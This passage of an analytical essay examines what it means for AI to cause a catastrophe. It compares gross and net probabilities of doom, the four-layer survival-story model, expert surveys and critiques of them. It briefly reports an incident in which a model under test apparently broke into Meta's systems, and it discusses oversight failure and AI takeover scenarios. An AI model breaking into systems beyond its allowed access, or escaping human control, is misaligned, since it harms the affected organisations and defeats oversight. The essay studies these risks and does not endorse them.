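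Blame is the least settled question. Much depends on what Irregular and Meta had reason to believe when the test began. A company that already knew the same fault had let another developer's model loose would be much harder to excuse than one that learned of the problem afterwards. Their contract might also matter, since it may have made one of them responsible for checking the connection. Porter and colleagues would say that the model can't be to blame for anything. Beckers designed his definition to apply to AI systems, and he counts any action that results from a program's correct operation as under the system's control. But a model that believed the other company was part of the exercise would probably not meet his epistemic condition. Meta said that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

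### The two notions compared

| Question | Minimal notion | Full causal attribution | The Meta break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | Answers this, provided the path and the risk meet the conditions | Answers this too | Yes |
| Which cause was *the* cause? | Leaves it open | Picks one out, usually by a standard of what is normal | The companies point to the misconfiguration, but it depends on the norm |
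| How much did each cause contribute? | Requires only a more than negligible rise in probability | Gives a figure, which varies with the measure and need not add up to 100 per cent | Degree 1 for the model's behaviour and for the misconfiguration |
| By what path? | Requires one that runs through AI's capabilities, which nobody has to be able to describe | Traces each path and shows where someone could have blocked it | Known in outline |
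| Through which agents? | Leaves it open | Names the people, institutions and AI systems involved | The model, Meta and Irregular, with the individuals unnamed |
| Who is to blame? | Implies nothing | Needs the agents' control, their beliefs and the alternatives they had | Open |
| Can anyone judge it before the event? | Yes, as a probability | Hardly ever, since it needs the details of what happened | Developers could have foreseen the risk, but not this sequence of events |

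## How the choice of notion changes probability estimates

Before a catastrophe happens, we can only estimate the probability that AI will be causally responsible for it. Two people who agree on how likely each possible future is can still give different probabilities if they mean different things by "AI will destroy humanity". At least one published estimate changes by a factor of two depending on which meaning is used.

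### The four-layer model

Accident researchers compare safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Cappelen and colleagues treat their four survival stories as such slices. Humanity dies out only if scientific barriers don't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), no ban stops it (cultural plateau), the systems' goals don't restrain them (alignment), and people can't reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

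Let *T*, *C*, *G* and *O* stand for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Then

P(doom) = P(not-*T*) × P(not-*C* | not-*T*) × P(not-*G* | not-*T*, not-*C*) × P(not-*O* | not-*T*, not-*C*, not-*G*)

Each factor is the chance that a layer fails given that all the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed if all four layers fail, but a single success is enough to save it. The table gives the results for five imaginary forecasters, along with the chance each assigns to a layer succeeding if the earlier ones have failed.

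| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Multiplying probabilities turns moderate disagreements into enormous ones. The preprint slightly exaggerates this effect by claiming that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. The figure is actually the ratio between their probabilities of doom. The strong optimist's probability of survival is 99.99 per cent, about three times the pessimist's 34.39 per cent.

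Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, and that P(doom) is at least 5 per cent. If you think there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the two plateaus succeeds, that leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) below 5 per cent, you then have to be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work.

In the model, humanity's chance of survival doesn't depend on which layer gets the credit for saving it. A footnote in the paper illustrates this with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. If both send a boat and he boards the first, we could argue about whether the second company also saved him, but the answer makes no difference to his chance of survival. The cause of humanity's destruction does matter, though, because the conclusion is about destruction by AI.

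### What has to be subtracted

To allow for other threats, Cappelen and colleagues would subtract the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, but they leave the details to the reader. The details are difficult because we could subtract either the chance that something else *does* destroy humanity when powerful AI exists, or the chance that something else *would have* destroyed it if nobody had built powerful AI. These chances can differ because AI may help to prevent other catastrophes, as the paper's footnote allows, or may kill everyone before something else does.

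An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose extremely powerful AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving. If it arrives, the chance of extinction is 30 per cent, made up of 29 per cent for extinction by AI and 1 per cent for extinction by something else. If it doesn't arrive, the chance of extinction is 4 per cent. Then

extinction with AI present: 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 per cent

extinction by AI: 0.25 × 0.29 = 7.25 per cent

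net increase due to AI: 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.04) = 6.5 per cent

The 7.5 per cent includes futures in which AI does no harm and an asteroid kills everyone. Removing these leaves 7.25 per cent, the *gross* probability that AI destroys humanity. The *net* figure of 6.5 per cent is lower because it is the difference between the total chance of extinction in our world, 10.5 per cent, and the chance in a world where nobody ever builds powerful AI, 4 per cent.

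The two figures are close only because the other threats are small. If the chance of extinction without AI were 35 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the net figure would be minus 1.25 per cent, while the gross probability would still be 7.25 per cent.

Whether we should subtract anything also depends on what counts as a survival story. If the four layers concern only AI, so that a plateau "succeeds" whenever powerful AI never arrives, the model's product is already 7.25 per cent and there is nothing to subtract. If a survival story requires humanity to survive, an asteroid strike that destroys humanity during a plateau counts as a failure. The product is then 10.5 per cent, and we have to subtract the 3.25 per cent chance that something else destroys humanity, with or without AI. Both methods give 7.25 per cent. Subtracting 3.25 per cent from 7.25 per cent would give 4 per cent,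 which is too low because the 7.25 per cent doesn't include the other threats. The paper guards against this mistake by stating in a parenthesis that any chance of destruction by other means must also be subtracted from the probability of the survival stories.

### The probability of necessity

Suppose that AI has arrived and humanity has died out. How likely is it that humanity would have survived without AI? Judea Pearl, whose work with Halpern supplied the definition of an actual cause, called this the *probability of necessity* in a 1999 paper:

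PN = P(*D* would not have occurred without *A* | *A* and *D* both occurred)

Nobody can observe the same world both with and without AI, so this probability is hard to estimate directly. Pearl showed that under two assumptions it depends only on ordinary conditional probabilities:

PN = [P(*D* | *A*) − P(*D* | not-*A*)] / P(*D* | *A*)

In the example this is (0.30 − 0.04) / 0.30 = 0.26 / 0.30, or about 87 per cent.

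One assumption is that nothing affects both whether AI arrives and how likely humanity is to die out anyway. Hostility between two states would violate this assumption if it made both AI and nuclear war more likely. The other assumption, *monotonicity*, is that AI never prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened.

Monotonicity is doubtful here. Suppose humanity dies out in 30 of a hundred futures with AI, and would have died out in 4 of the same hundred without it. If AI never saves humanity from another threat, as monotonicity requires, those 4 are all among the 30. The other 26 extinctions wouldn't have happened without AI, so the probability of necessity is about 87 per cent. But if AI stopped a pandemic in one of the 4, only 3 of the 30 extinctions would have happened anyway, and the probability rises to 90 per cent. If AI saved humanity in all 4, it rises to 100 per cent.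 So without monotonicity, 87 per cent is the lowest possible value. With the same two totals, the more often AI saves humanity from other threats, the more likely it is that any extinction that does occur depended on AI.

The probability of necessity also differs from the probability that AI destroyed humanity. In the example, AI destroys humanity in 29 of the 30 extinctions, or about 97 per cent. The probability of necessity is lower, at 87 per cent, because the but-for test does not count AI as a cause when something else would have ended humanity later.

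### Which number to use

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 0.25 × 0.29 | 7.25% |
| If powerful AI arrives, how likely is it to destroy humanity? | 0.29 | 29% |
| How much does the possibility of AI add to humanity's risk of extinction? | 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.04) | 6.5 percentage points |
| If AI has arrived and humanity has died out, how likely is it that humanity would have survived without AI? | 0.26 / 0.30 | 87%, or more if AI also prevents extinctions |
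| How much would building powerful AI raise the risk of extinction? | 0.30 − 0.04 | 26 percentage points |

The 7.25 per cent figure fits the working definition of causal responsibility, which depends on what AI causes and not on what would have happened instead. Premise two of the original argument concerns the 29 per cent figure.

The relevant figure for deciding whether humanity should build powerful AI is 26 percentage points. Multiplying it by 0.25, the chance that people will build the AI, would be a mistake, because whether to build it is the very thing being decided. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom *given* a safety strategy may be a better guide to action than the unconditional probability. The decision also depends on the benefits of AI and on what would happen otherwise. For example, a laboratory can't reduce the risk by 26 points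 by stopping if a rival is about to build the same system.

The probability of necessity would be a poor guide to this decision. A technology that raised the chance of extinction from one in a billion to ten in a billion would have a probability of necessity of 90 per cent, even though hardly anyone should worry about it.

### Loss of control, or every catastrophe that involves AI

People who give estimates rarely specify which of these quantities they mean. An entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is unusually explicit. It assumes that by 2070 someone has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. On that assumption, it puts the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6 per cent, and of any AGI-related existential catastrophe at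 about 12 per cent. "Loss of control" here means that people can't limit, steer or stop what an AI system does, which is different from the political loss of control that Cappelen and colleagues say humanity survives.

The other 6 per cent comes mainly from people misusing AI systems they control, for example to engineer a pandemic or make a dictatorship permanent. Someone who thinks AI destroys humanity only when it escapes human control will therefore say 6 per cent. The working definition also counts decisions people make because of what AI can do, so it gives an answer closer to 12 per cent. This figure is approximate because the 12 per cent total also includes futures in which humanity merely settles for mediocre values and institutions.

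The division into equal halves depends on how the model classifies catastrophes with more than one cause. If a power-seeking AI system corrupts public debate and this leads to a nuclear war, the model counts the catastrophe as loss of control, although people also decided to fire the missiles. Assigning such cases to misuse would lower the 6 per cent estimate for loss of control, even if no one's expectations about the future changed.

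The estimate also relies on causal judgements by people who had little guidance on how to make them. It starts with forecasts by users of the website Metaculus, who gave a 38 per cent chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI "failure-mode". Multiplying these gives about 17 per cent, and dividing by a 65 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26 per cent for an AGI-related catastrophe of any kind, including one from which humanity recovers. The entry then attributes 65 per cent of those catastrophes to causes other than loss of control. But the forecasters may not have counted it as an AI failure if a system helped a terrorist design a virus exactly as he asked.

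Both final figures are gross probabilities, meaning they include catastrophes that would have happened without AGI. If terrorists or generals would have caused a third of the misuse catastrophes without AGI, the net increase would be about 10 percentage points rather than 12.

### What the surveys ask

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 questions were almost the same as those in the previous two rounds, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results, which come from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

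The 2023 survey asked about human extinction in several ways. One version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely it was that human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcomes. A third repeated the first question but limited it to the next hundred years. Each respondent saw only one of these versions.

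A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also one that AI advances helped to cause. But AI advances could also help to cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, for example if terrorists used a system that worked perfectly. The estimate for loss of control should therefore be lower. Restricting the cause in this way halved the estimate in the contest entry, but in the survey the median was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two survey questions, so no individual need have been inconsistent. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a general one that includes it, and mentioning a loss of control may have had this effect.

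A fourth question asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to judge the *overall* impact on humanity. They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are closer to a net estimate, because a researcher who expected nuclear war to end humanity anyway might think AI would probably destroy it first, yet not call AI's overall impact extremely bad.

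AI Impacts described the answers to the four questions as consistent. DailyAI reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures show that the concern is widespread, but the answers vary too much for anyone to quote a single median without saying which question it answers.

The fourth round of the survey came out in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the general question about AI advances rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 18.3 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become twice as worried. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, only 51 per cent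 of respondents gave 10 per cent or more. People like round numbers, so if a few more had written 5 instead of 10, the combined median would have been below 10 per cent.

The combined figures also hide any difference between the versions. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a mean of 18 per cent and a median of 10 per cent from 1,489 answers to a question on extinction or severe disempowerment, but that is the number of answers to all three versions together. About a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

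Cappelen and colleagues say in their reply to critics that their estimates fit well with surveys of this kind. The agreement is weak evidence for either set of estimates, because a respondent who read "causing" as "making more likely than it would otherwise be" was estimating a different probability from the one estimated with the four-layer model.

These distinctions may seem too fine to matter when the probability estimates are themselves guesses. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they are guesses, because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate the odds of extinction by AI and no reliable theory from which to deduce them. It cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median for forecasters with strong track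 records was 0.38 per cent. A track record also can't show whom to trust about rare events. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect that an otherwise perfect forecaster never gave a probability below 1 per cent.

Those forecasters' estimates differed by far more than a factor of two, so they will still disagree after settling what "caused by AI" means. But settling it would remove the part of their disagreement that comes from defining the phrase differently.

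### Upper and lower bounds

Dung thinks the four-layer model will tend to overestimate the danger, because humanity might survive in a way that nobody has listed. In his example, many superhuman AI systems exist, most of them with goals that conflict with ours, and people can't control them. Humanity survives only because the other systems would resist any system that tried to take over. This isn't a plateau or alignment, and it isn't oversight in any normal sense, since people aren't doing the overseeing.

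Adding a fifth layer called "any other way of surviving" would make the list complete, but Dung points out that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He recommends also listing the ways AI might destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities, with adjustments for overlap. This method tends to underestimate the danger, because there may be ways that nobody has listed. Survival stories therefore give an upper bound on P(doom), and destruction stories give a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

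This test works only if both estimates use the same notion of causing. In the earlier example, someone who added up the probabilities of most of the ways AI might destroy humanity could arrive at a lower bound of 7 per cent. Someone else could calculate that AI adds at most 6.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The lower bound would then exceed the upper bound, although neither person had made a mistake.

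In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AI systems as a fifth survival story and agree that their model gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

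The comparison relies on experience that we lack with AI. We have seen people miss parties often enough to know why they do, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so we can't know whether the list includes most of the ways to survive it. Both bounds also depend on the estimates for the listed stories. If someone overestimates alignment's chance of success, the "upper bound" may be too low.

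### Possibilities and consequences that nobody can estimate

Grossi has a different complaint, which would make the four-layer estimate too low. Suppose you know nothing about the layers and give each a 50 per cent chance, for a P(doom) of 6.25 per cent. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch other AI, and those work only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. If alignment has failed, they will fail too. If they make up half of the possible success of oversight, its chance of success falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and P(doom) becomes

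0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375 per cent

He calls this an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but it is an increase of 50 per cent. When he also removes the oversight methods that amount to a ban on research, since these must already have failed, P(doom) rises to about 10.4 per cent.

Whether this is a correction depends on what the original 50 per cent meant. In the model, that figure is the chance that oversight succeeds *given* that alignment and both plateaus have failed, so someone who answers 50 per cent may already have excluded the methods that rely on them. But the condition is easy to forget, and Grossi is right that 50 per cent for everything isn't a neutral starting point.

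The same is true of a layer for unknown ways of surviving. If we give it a 50 per cent chance, P(doom) falls from 6.25 to 3.125 per cent. If we then learn that it contains four separate survival stories and give each a 50 per cent chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39 per cent. Grossi calls this *state-space uncertainty*, meaning that we don't know all the possibilities. He concludes that we probably can't give P(doom) a definite value or even a range, only a value that depends on what we assume about the unknown stories.

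*Option uncertainty* is uncertainty about what a choice will lead to. Grossi suggests that after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, a lack of money for nuclear research may have delayed safer reactors, so the response to the danger may have increased it. Similarly, an attempt to ban AI research could leave people less able to control AI if the ban failed. The attempt could also make alignment less likely, because a powerful system that studied the record of it might conclude that humanity was a threat to its existence.

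The four-layer formula doesn't distinguish a failed ban from one that nobody tried, because the cultural plateau layer fails in both cases. This distinction could matter more than anything else in the model to someone deciding whether to try a ban. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that science won't stop AI and alignment will fail. Oversight has a 50 per cent chance of success if nobody tries a ban, but only 30 per cent after a failed attempt. If a ban has a 20 per cent chance of working, trying one raises the risk of destruction from 50 per cent to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. Trying a ban would reduce the risk only if it had more than about a 29 per cent chance of working.
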